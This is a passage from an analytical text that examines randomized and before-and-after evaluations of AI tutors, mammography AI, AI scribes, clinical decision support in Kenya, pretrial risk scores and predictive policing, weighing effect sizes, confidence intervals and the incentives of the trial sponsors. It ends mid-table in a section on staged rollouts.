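Google had better results in Sierra Leone with Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of its Gemini chatbot. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with the organization Fab AI that enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Gemini in some lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose 0.258 SD more than those of the other classes (p = 0.029).

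The confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, which ranges from almost no gain to a larger one than most tutoring programs achieve. Google translates the central estimate into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, a large figure partly because pupils in poorer countries typically learn so little in a year. Pupils who began with stronger mathematics gained more. On that trend, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06 SD.

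Google was testing its own product, Gemini, so it had an interest in the result. To limit bias, it registered its analysis plan in advance, and an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so the training can't explain the difference between the groups.

### Why the results disagree

| | Tennessee | Sierra Leone |
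|---|---|---|
| Who started the conversation with the tutor | Usually the pupil | The teacher, as part of a planned lesson |
| How pupils worked | Individually | In pairs, followed by a class discussion |
| Use | About 30 minutes of practice a week, with fewer than two chats | About 15 hours of Gemini lessons in total |
| Comparison group | Remedial sessions, usually with other software | Ordinary lessons without Gemini |
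| Test | A national test that the district already used | A test of the local curriculum, written for the trial |

Pupils in Tennessee had to choose to ask for help, and they usually didn't. In Sierra Leone, the lessons consisted of conversations with Gemini. Teachers prepared the opening questions, and pupils and Gemini exchanged more than 113,000 messages. The extra use may explain much of the difference in results, but Google's trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the tablets, the work in pairs or the new lesson format.

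Pupils may make little use of a tutoring program even when an adult encourages them. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two small trials with 355 American elementary pupils who all had access to an AI reading tutor. Some also had a human helper to encourage them. Without a helper, pupils averaged two to five minutes a week on the program, and nearly half never used it. Helpers added one to four minutes a week, which left usage far below the 30 minutes the provider recommended, and reading scores didn't improve.

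Results also depend on the test, since pupils tend to gain more on a test of what they have just been taught than on a broad one. Even the unit can change the size of a result. Oreopoulos and Low report the same second-year gain in Tennessee as 0.084 when the unit is the spread of scores among all pupils in the schools, and as 0.116 when it is the spread in the comparison group, whose scores varied less. Comparing effects from different countries to two decimal places therefore makes little sense.

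An AI tutor can do harm if it does the work for students. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style help avoided the harm. In Sierra Leone, only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution.

### Whether the AI tutor trials have caught up

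The Tennessee trial's results came out in August 2026, about three years after Khanmigo's launch. The results showed low use, which Khan Academy had already noticed in its own data. Because so few pupils were opening Khanmigo themselves, the company had redesigned it to start automatically during practice. Khan wrote that every partner district would use the new version that school year.

The trial therefore doesn't show how well the redesigned Khanmigo works, since the redesign changed the feature that seems to have limited its effect. The trial is more useful to a district deciding whether to buy Khan Academy for remedial classes, at about $15 per pupil, because most of the gain probably came from structured practice, which doesn't depend on how the chatbot opens. Results from the state's own tests weren't yet available. They would show whether the gain extends to a test that isn't linked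 to the platform's exercises.

Google was faster, launching Guided Learning in August 2025 and reporting the Sierra Leone results the following May. Even so, it replaced the underlying model before the trial ended, so pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three. Google says it chose not to test one particular model because schools would use the latest. That is reasonable if most of the benefit came from the way teachers ran the lessons. The results came early enough to help Sierra Leone's education ministry decide whether to expand the program, although the estimate is imprecise and nobody yet knows whether the gains last.

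A district that already has practice software can't learn from these trials whether adding an AI tutor would raise scores over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low also randomized access to a tutor in one class. Pupils with access did better on the next question, but the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default on January 29, 2026, with no detectable change in how often the Tennessee pupils sent it messages. It could have learned more by making the switch in a random half of its schools first and comparing their scores with those of the schools still waiting.

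## Randomized trials of health IT

Doctors have relied on randomized trials for much longer than teachers have, but most medical software has reached patients without one. US rules allow this. The HITECH Act treated electronic records as infrastructure and paid hospitals simply for using them. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which rarely requires a trial that measures patients' health. A 2016 law also exempted some software that advises doctors, as long as they can check the reasons for its advice.

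Software for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) shows the difference a trial can make. One generation spread across the United States before anyone knew whether it helped, while researchers in Sweden tested a later one in a large randomized trial.

### The first mammography software

The early programs, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on a mammogram. A radiologist usually read it first, then checked the marks before making a final decision. The FDA approved the first program in 1998, but fewer than 5% of potential users adopted it at first, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. Low fees for reading mammograms had contributed to a shortage of radiologists, and Medicare responded by paying more for mammograms read with CAD.

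That payment was in place by 2002. Radiologists used CAD for 5% of digital screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

Researchers found that computer-aided detection (CAD) didn't help radiologists read mammograms. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues reported that radiologists at community clinics between 1998 and 2002 were less accurate overall when they used CAD. A second study, in 2011, found that CAD led radiologists to call back more healthy women without catching more of the cancers. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* summarizes both studies.

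These studies weren't randomized, so clinics that bought CAD may have differed from those that didn't. The 2007 results also came from the technology's first years, and a vendor could fairly say that its product had improved. That objection was weaker by 2015, when Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms from 323,973 women, read with and without CAD between 2003 and 2009. They found no gain in accuracy either. By the following year, more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography had CAD, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

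Reasonably credible evidence on CAD became available nine years after approval, while clinics still used the software studied and insurers still paid for each use. Adoption kept rising afterwards.

In accuracy tests on sets of images chosen to include many cancers, CAD alone had found more of the cancers than radiologists did, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. But it also put one or two false marks on each case. Radiologists find around five cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary screening, so they would have to look at 1,000 to 2,000 false marks for every five cancers. Because they would dismiss nearly every mark, they would sometimes dismiss a correct one.

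A large British trial was more encouraging. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* notes that one radiologist with CAD did about as well as two without it. In Britain two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so CAD could save one of them the work. American clinics normally use one, so they added CAD to that radiologist's reading.

### The Swedish trial of AI

The newer programs use neural networks that learn from images what cancer looks like, whereas CAD relied on features its designers had specified by hand. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested one of the newer programs, Transpara. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, American and European regulators have cleared Transpara for sale, so hospitals can buy it without waiting for a result like MASAI's.

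Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists (Lund University, 2026). Swedish cancer charities and public bodies paid for the trial.

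*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an initial safety check on the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052), but it was good evidence that AI wasn't causing radiologists to miss more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the later analysis of detection, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

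The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

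The researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, and defined "much worse" as an interval cancer rate at least 20% higher. The top of the confidence interval, 18% higher, is just inside that limit. But the confidence interval also includes no difference, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction as a finding. By Lehr's rule, a trial would need about 600,000 women per arm to detect a difference that small, and MASAI had about 53,000.

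Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (sensitivity, p = 0.031). It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (specificity).

The benefit to women of the extra detection is less clear. AI screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, if they fell at all. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Some were presumably dangerous cancers caught early, but others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women treated for those are worse off.

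The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers found with AI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But many cancers that would never have caused harm also fit that description. The higher sensitivity doesn't show whether the benefit is real, since an extra harmless cancer raises it as much as a dangerous one. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings would suggest that AI had mostly found the same cancers sooner. The trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

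| | CAD in the United States | AI in the Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|
| How the software recognized cancer | Features specified by its designers | Patterns a neural network learned from images |
| What it did | Added marks for a radiologist to check | Decided whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and added marks |
| Alternative | Usually one radiologist without the software | Two radiologists without the software |
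| Reward for using it | A higher fee | Less reading |
| When researchers measured its effect | After Medicare had begun paying for it | As the women were screened |

Better software probably explains some of the improvement, but MASAI can't show how much, because the Swedish researchers also changed how radiologists worked. The British result suggests that even the old software could have been useful if it had replaced a second reader.

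MASAI's evidence on workload and detection came in time for screening programs that still have two radiologists read each mammogram. The software has probably changed since 2022, but letting one radiologist read low-risk mammograms should save time with a newer version too. The evidence on interval cancers took longer because researchers had to wait two years after the last screening, and some programs adopted AI before it was available. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes AI already in routine use in Germany.

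### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the doctor's note. By June 2025, 62.6% of American hospitals using Epic, the country's largest record system, belonged to a health system that had adopted a scribe or was installing one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). That figure overstates use because it includes hospitals where few doctors had started using one. One academic health system gave scribes to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, scribes accounted for 20.1% of visit notes, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). There was no comparison group because everyone got the tool at once.

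In November 2025, the University of California, Los Angeles published what it calls the first randomized trial of AI scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The university and the National Institutes of Health funded the two-month trial.

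Doctors given Nabla, an AI scribe, cut the time they spent on each note by 41 seconds, but the comparison group also got faster, by 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The 23-second difference would save a doctor with 20 visits a day less than eight minutes. Relative to the comparison group, Nabla reduced writing time by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX, another AI scribe, reduced it by 1.7%, which was not significant. The two confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't show that Nabla is better than DAX. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, and may have saved more time in those visits.

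Scores on a burnout questionnaire improved by about 7% with either scribe, compared with doctors who had none. That is surprising for DAX, which saved almost no time. Doctors may find a visit less tiring when they can listen without taking notes. They also knew whether they had been given a scribe, so those who wanted one and got it may have answered more cheerfully.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, encountered the same puzzle in a larger, non-randomized study. They concluded that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout reported in earlier studies, according to the health system's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Doctors also saw about half a visit more each week, so they may have used some of the saved time for extra work.

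A University of Wisconsin trial found a larger time saving. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a randomized rollout, in three waves, of the company Abridge's AI scribe to 66 clinicians. After removing a few extreme values that their data processing had created, the researchers found that the scribe cut time spent on notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. The reduction in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant after a similar correction.

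The Wisconsin clinicians had volunteered and typically used the scribe for 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA, which may explain much of the difference in time saved. Across the whole group, the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% over the trial, but this figure has no comparison group.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, an earlier study of 263 clinicians in six health systems, has the same problem. The share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but they may have signed up at an unusually bad time, so burnout might have fallen without the scribes. Similarly, Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record year for traffic deaths, when deaths might have fallen anyway.

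*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviewed 13 studies of scribes, including two randomized trials. Even with studies pooled, the range of effects on burnout that a new hospital could expect included no effect.

These trials measured the effect on clinicians, not on patients' health. At UCLA, doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event. A mistake in a note could affect a patient's treatment months later, when another doctor relies on it, so a two-month trial could easily miss the harm.

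The trials came too late to inform most hospitals' original purchases, though they could help hospitals decide whether to renew their contracts. Wisconsin's health system did better because it ran its own trial before expanding its use of Abridge's AI scribe. It has since given the scribe to 556 clinicians and reports saving $4.4 million on remote human scribes. But Abridge can update its product without telling anyone, so the researchers check every two weeks for sudden changes in how long clinicians spend on notes.

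### From better decisions to better health

Hospitals also use software that reminds doctors of guidelines, warns them about mistakes or suggests a diagnosis. Researchers can detect changes in doctors' decisions much more easily than changes in patients' health. For example, if a hypothetical reminder raised the share of patients who get a certain drug from 60% to 66%, a trial would need about 1,000 patients per arm to detect the change, by Lehr's rule.

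Suppose that the drug prevents one heart attack for every 50 people who take it, and that 5% of patients would have one without the reminder. With the reminder, six more people in every 100 take the drug, so the rate of heart attacks falls from 5% to 4.88%. A trial would need more than 500,000 patients per arm to detect that change, so few trials could show that the reminder prevents heart attacks, even though it may well be worth having.

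Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has introduced several tools to support clinical decisions. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added reminders based on fixed rules to its electronic records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, Penda's clinicians were following guidelines more than 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%. The entire difference can't be attributed to the rules, because Penda was making other improvements at the same time and the baseline wasn't its own. The rules also covered only some common conditions.

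### Language-model advice in Kenya

In February 2024, Penda gave its clinicians AI Consult, which let them ask a language model for feedback on a visit. They used it in only about 60% of visits. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 checks every visit automatically, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It shows a green light if it detects no problem, a yellow light for a moderate concern, and a red warning for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its scope, so Penda didn't need the regulator's approval.

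Penda and OpenAI first compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not significant.

The reviewers judged care from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since the tool used its model and its employees helped write the paper.

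A more independent trial followed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Most of the researchers were from Kenyan and British institutions, some were from Penda, and none were from OpenAI. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial with money from the Gates Foundation.

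The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. These raw rates are hard to compare directly because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have made no difference.

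Reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. But the researchers detected no improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

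Reviewers examined 1,000 of the red warnings and rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice completely in fewer than one in five cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, but it wouldn't help much if clinicians kept ignoring it.

The results came out in mid-2026, about two and a half years after Penda introduced AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues describe them as a benchmark for one moment, because language models change quickly. The trial shows that this version did not halve treatment failures, but a health ministry can't learn from it whether there was a smaller benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers and PATH's chief AI officer, is already working to bring the tool to other countries.

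The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. Mateen told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That is enough to detect a fall from 2% to about 1.75%, by Lehr's rule and the trial's allowance for patients who share a clinician.

Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so it reaches 139,000 in less than five months. Following up patients is harder, because the team telephoned each one twice and had doctors review every reported failure. The researchers decided not to extend the trial because of the work and money required.

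## Randomized trials of criminal-justice risk tools

In Nairobi, clinicians often ignored the software's advice. In Dane County's trial of a pretrial risk score, court officials' decisions moved towards the advice they were given, but outcomes still didn't detectably change.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County study as the first real-world randomized trial of an algorithmic risk score in criminal justice. Researchers had used randomized trials to test bail guidelines in New York and Philadelphia decades earlier.

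### What the commissioners saw

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a defendant. Three are age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, and whether another charge was already pending. The other six are past misdemeanor convictions, past felony convictions, past violent convictions, a past sentence to jail or prison, missed court dates in the last two years, and older missed court dates.

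The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A second step, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), combines the scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources to recommend bail and supervision terms. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the scoring is the same everywhere, but each place writes its own framework. A trial in one county therefore tests the national score together with that county's rules for using it.

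In Dane County, a court commissioner decides whether a defendant can leave on a signature bond, a written promise to return, or must deposit cash. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. For even-numbered cases, the commissioner and the lawyers received a printout of the scores and the recommendation. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years.

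Random assignment was especially useful here because the county had also shortened the wait for a first hearing, reduced drug testing and sent more text-message reminders about court dates. With a before-and-after comparison, researchers could easily have attributed the effect of the reminders to the score. The design's one weakness was that the same commissioners handled both groups. What they learned from the printouts may have influenced their decisions in the other group, which would make the score's effect look smaller.

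### What changed and what didn't

Commissioners followed the printout to some extent. Danser and colleagues reported in January 2024 that, among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, commissioners released 45% on a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% without the printout to 30% with it. Low-scoring defendants tended to get easier terms.

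These changes roughly cancelled out. In the first year's data, which cover 1,891 people at their first hearing in the study, 705 defendants in each group received a signature bond. The score changed which defendants had to pay, but not how many. Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less when commissioners had the printout.

In the final results, 28% of defendants with the printout were arrested or cited for a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of those without it. The two groups did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

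### How much "no effect" rules out

Danser and colleagues concluded that the tool "simply had no effect", and the Dane County Community Justice Council tells the public the same thing, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong.

The published summary of the final report gives percentages without case totals or confidence intervals, but readers can estimate both. There were 2,262 arrests in the first 12 months. At that rate, there would be about 5,650 in 30 months, or 2,800 in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in new crime would then run from about 1 percentage point lower with the score to about 3 points higher.

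That is good evidence against a large reduction in crime, but it leaves room for a small improvement or a moderate harm. By Lehr's rule, a trial of this size can detect a difference of about 3.4 points. Detecting a difference of one point from a base of 27% would take

16 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.01² ≈ 31,500 people per arm

which is about 28 years of Dane County's cases.

Danser and colleagues also wrote that the tool caused no harm. In the first year's data, 60 of 948 defendants with the printout were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 49 of 943 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 1 percentage point lower to 3 points higher. The final report, with more cases, found no significant difference either, but a trial of this size could miss a worrying increase in such a rare outcome.

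### Two possible reasons

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call guesses. One is that the score did not distinguish well between risky and safe defendants. Among defendants who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores.

That comparison may understate how well the score predicts. A defendant can't miss court or commit a street crime while in jail, so if high-scoring people spent longer there, they had fewer chances to do either. Studies in other places also found modest accuracy, from 0.55 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, according to Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research Summary* (2021).

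The other explanation is that bail itself has little effect on whether people misbehave. The researchers estimated that the commissioner's decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of people in Dane County, who would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if given, for example, low cash bail.

If one defendant in twenty responds to cash bail, the trial had almost no chance of detecting a benefit. At a score of 5, the printout moved about 13 in every 100 defendants from a signature bond to cash bail. If one in twenty of them responds, the printout changes the behavior of fewer than one defendant in 100. Even a score that identified exactly the right people could prevent trouble among at most five defendants in 100.

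If the score ranks people badly, a county could replace it with a better one. If bail rarely affects behavior, better predictions won't help, and the county would do more good by changing what it offers defendants. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because it randomized the printout and not the bail.

### Whether the decisions got better

A tool can make decisions worse, so showing that commissioners responded to the printout doesn't show that their decisions improved. Improvement is hard to measure because when a commissioner requires someone to post cash, researchers can't observe what that person would have done on a signature bond.

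Imai and colleagues estimated how many defendants fall into each of several types, such as people who would stay out of trouble under any decision and people who would offend only if released on easy terms. They then examined how the risk tool's printout changed decisions for each type. In the first year's data, they found hints that it made commissioners more lenient with women and stricter with high-scoring men. They also found that the tool's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless a county places a high priority on preventing new crime.

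Those estimates could be wrong if information missing from the data influenced both the commissioner's decision and the defendant's later behavior. For example, lawyers sometimes told the commissioner about a defendant's job or family, which the data didn't include. Imai and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to this problem.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare decisions with a method that needs no such assumption. They consider two kinds of mistake: releasing somebody on a signature bond who then gets into trouble, and demanding cash from somebody who would have behaved without it. They observe the first kind directly and use random assignment to infer how the second differs between the groups. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond, so if more of these people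 received one in one group, fewer of them had to pay cash there.

The first year's counts show how this works for new crime:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, so the outcome on a signature bond is unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

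The first kind of mistake fell by 1.1 percentage points. The share of people who got a signature bond and behaved rose by 0.7 points, so the second kind must have fallen by 0.7. Altogether, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, but the confidence interval runs from 9 points fewer mistakes to 5.5 points more, so commissioners may have become noticeably better or somewhat worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues accurately report that the score did not significantly improve decisions, but they go too far in calling the error rate "unchanged".

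The evidence was clearer that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the commissioners. Commissioners who did not see the printout disagreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases, and the recommendation was usually harsher than their decision. Following it automatically would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without it. A large language model also did worse than the commissioners.

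This way of counting is also flawed, because it treats cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even those who would misbehave on cash bail too. If cash bail changes the behavior of only one person in twenty, many of the decisions counted as correct prevent no misconduct.

An ordinary risk score treats two defendants alike if they have the same risk of committing a crime when released, even if bail would stop one of them and have no effect on the other. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead considers what each defendant would do under either decision. The paper sets out how to judge decisions by this standard but doesn't build a score that courts could use.

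### Larger numbers in Utah

Imai and colleagues applied the 2026 method to a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties. Utah judges make the first bail decision online from written files, without a hearing. Because of this, reading the same police affidavits as the judges gave the researchers a stronger basis for their assumptions.

The paper focuses on the method and does not report a simple average effect, but one can be calculated from its tables. The Utah figures below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

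| | Dane County, first-year data | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Release without payment, no score | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Release without payment, with score | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| New crime, no score | 28.0% | 16.3% |
| New crime, with score | 27.3% | 17.1% |
| Difference in new crime, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | −0.7 (−4.7 to 3.4) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |

In Utah, the score made judges more lenient overall. Release without payment rose by about 5 percentage points, far too much to be chance, while the change in new crime was small and may be zero. Someone who cares mainly about reducing money bail could call that a success. However, the paper doesn't report days in jail, and defendants whom a judge decides to release may stay in jail because of another case or an immigration hold.

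The same score had different effects because the judges' existing practices differed. Dane County's commissioners were already more lenient than their framework, so it could do little to make their decisions more lenient. Utah's judges required cash bail in most of the cases where the framework recommended release. A county deciding whether to adopt the PSA would learn more from comparing its judges' current decisions with the framework's recommendations than from an average across trials.

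Imai and colleagues also found that whether the score seems to help depends on the reader's values. The more harm a reader thinks cash bail does, the better the Utah judges' decisions with the score look compared with their decisions without it. That may be why *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the wider research, doesn't settle whether courts should use these tools, even though it finds at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

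### The Iowa trials that never finished

The same Harvard group began trials in two Iowa counties in 2018, Polk in January and Linn in July. Each would randomize for two years and then follow the defendants for two more. Polk's courts were busy enough that its trial could have been much larger than Dane County's.

Neither trial reached that point. In May 2018 Iowa legislators voted to end use of the PSA immediately. Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed that provision but stopped the pilot at the end of the year, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018). She said the state should study the data before deciding whether to authorize the tool.

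*A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) covers unfinished randomized trials in two Iowa counties. The researchers had outcomes for only 4,266 of 6,690 cases in Polk County and 234 of 607 in Linn County. Cases that end within a few months tend to involve lighter charges and shorter criminal records, so even the Polk figures were a poor guide to the court's full caseload. The researchers saw no credible evidence of an effect in either direction, declined to endorse their own numbers, and asked the state to let the trials finish.

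A 2019 Iowa law banned the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) until the legislature authorized it. Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts* (2019) reports that the owner of a large bail bond company, which stood to lose business, had hired lobbyists and increased his political donations. The site favored the PSA, and the donations may not have influenced the law. The legislator behind the ban said that colleagues were concerned about transparency.

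The tool's sponsor had paid for the trials and the tool's opponents ended them, whereas Pritchett's theory is about sponsors who avoid evidence. The lack of results then counted against the tool. A director of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that wanted the program to continue, told Bleeding Heartland that he had looked for data to justify extending it but that the Harvard study had "failed to provide that data".

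### Forecasting where crime will happen

Police departments also use software that forecasts where crime will happen instead of who will commit it. Two randomized experiments on such forecasts reached different conclusions.

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) reports on a RAND trial in Louisiana. Randomly chosen police districts received monthly forecasts of property crime, while others kept using ordinary maps of recent crimes. The researchers found no significant reduction in crime, but with only six districts and seven months of data, they could have missed a useful effect. The districts with forecasts also didn't hold the planning meetings the program called for, and their commanders used the forecasts in different ways.

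In Los Angeles, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) randomized days instead of districts, which gave them many more units to compare. Officers in three police divisions received a daily map of small areas to patrol, drawn up by either an algorithm or a crime analyst. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* reports that the algorithm correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Patrols based on the algorithm's maps were associated with 7.4% less crime at average levels of patrol time, while patrols based on the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

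The first of those results is evidence of accuracy, and the second is weaker than it looks. The 7.4% comes from relating crime to the time officers spent in the marked areas, which was not randomly assigned. On a quiet day, officers answer fewer calls and have more time to patrol, so crime would be lower when patrol time was higher even if patrolling did nothing. The same bias should have affected the days with analysts' maps, so the lack of a significant result on those days favors the algorithm. But a difference in significance doesn't establish that the two results differ.

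Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software. Shreveport's evaluators had no product to sell, but tested a different forecasting model, updated monthly instead of daily, in a department that only partly carried out the plan. The results could disagree because of the software, the policing or the analysis. To separate these explanations, a department would need to compare total crime on algorithm days with total crime on analyst days, in a trial conducted by people with no stake in the company.

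## Staged rollouts and before-and-after comparisons

An institution that randomizes the order of a staged rollout, as Campbell recommended, can compare sites that have the tool with sites still waiting. If every site gets the tool at once, researchers usually have to compare results before and after the rollout and estimate what would have happened without the tool.

### Subtracting the trend

Suppose a group of 12 hospitals installs software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before the rollout, 10.5% of patients with sepsis die, and a year later 7.5% do. The software may not have caused all of this drop of three deaths per 100 patients, because the death rate may already have been falling.

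In these invented figures, three of the hospitals get the software in the second quarter:

| Share of sepsis patients who die | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals that get the software | 9.0% | 7.5% | −1.5 points |
| Nine hospitals still waiting | 11.0% | 10.5% | −0.5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1.0 point |

The waiting hospitals improved by half a point without the software, so only one point of the improvement at the three hospitals that had it counts as its effect. This method is called difference-in-differences. Comparing the two groups in quarter 2 alone would have suggested an effect of three points, because the three hospitals had fewer deaths to begin with.

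Difference-in-differences removes any fixed gap between the groups. It assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the software. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

### A rollout in random order

In a stepped-wedge design, the hospital group repeats this comparison until every site has the software. It randomly divides the 12 hospitals into four groups of three, and one group switches to the software each quarter. Bold figures show the death rate in quarters when a group had the software.

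| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
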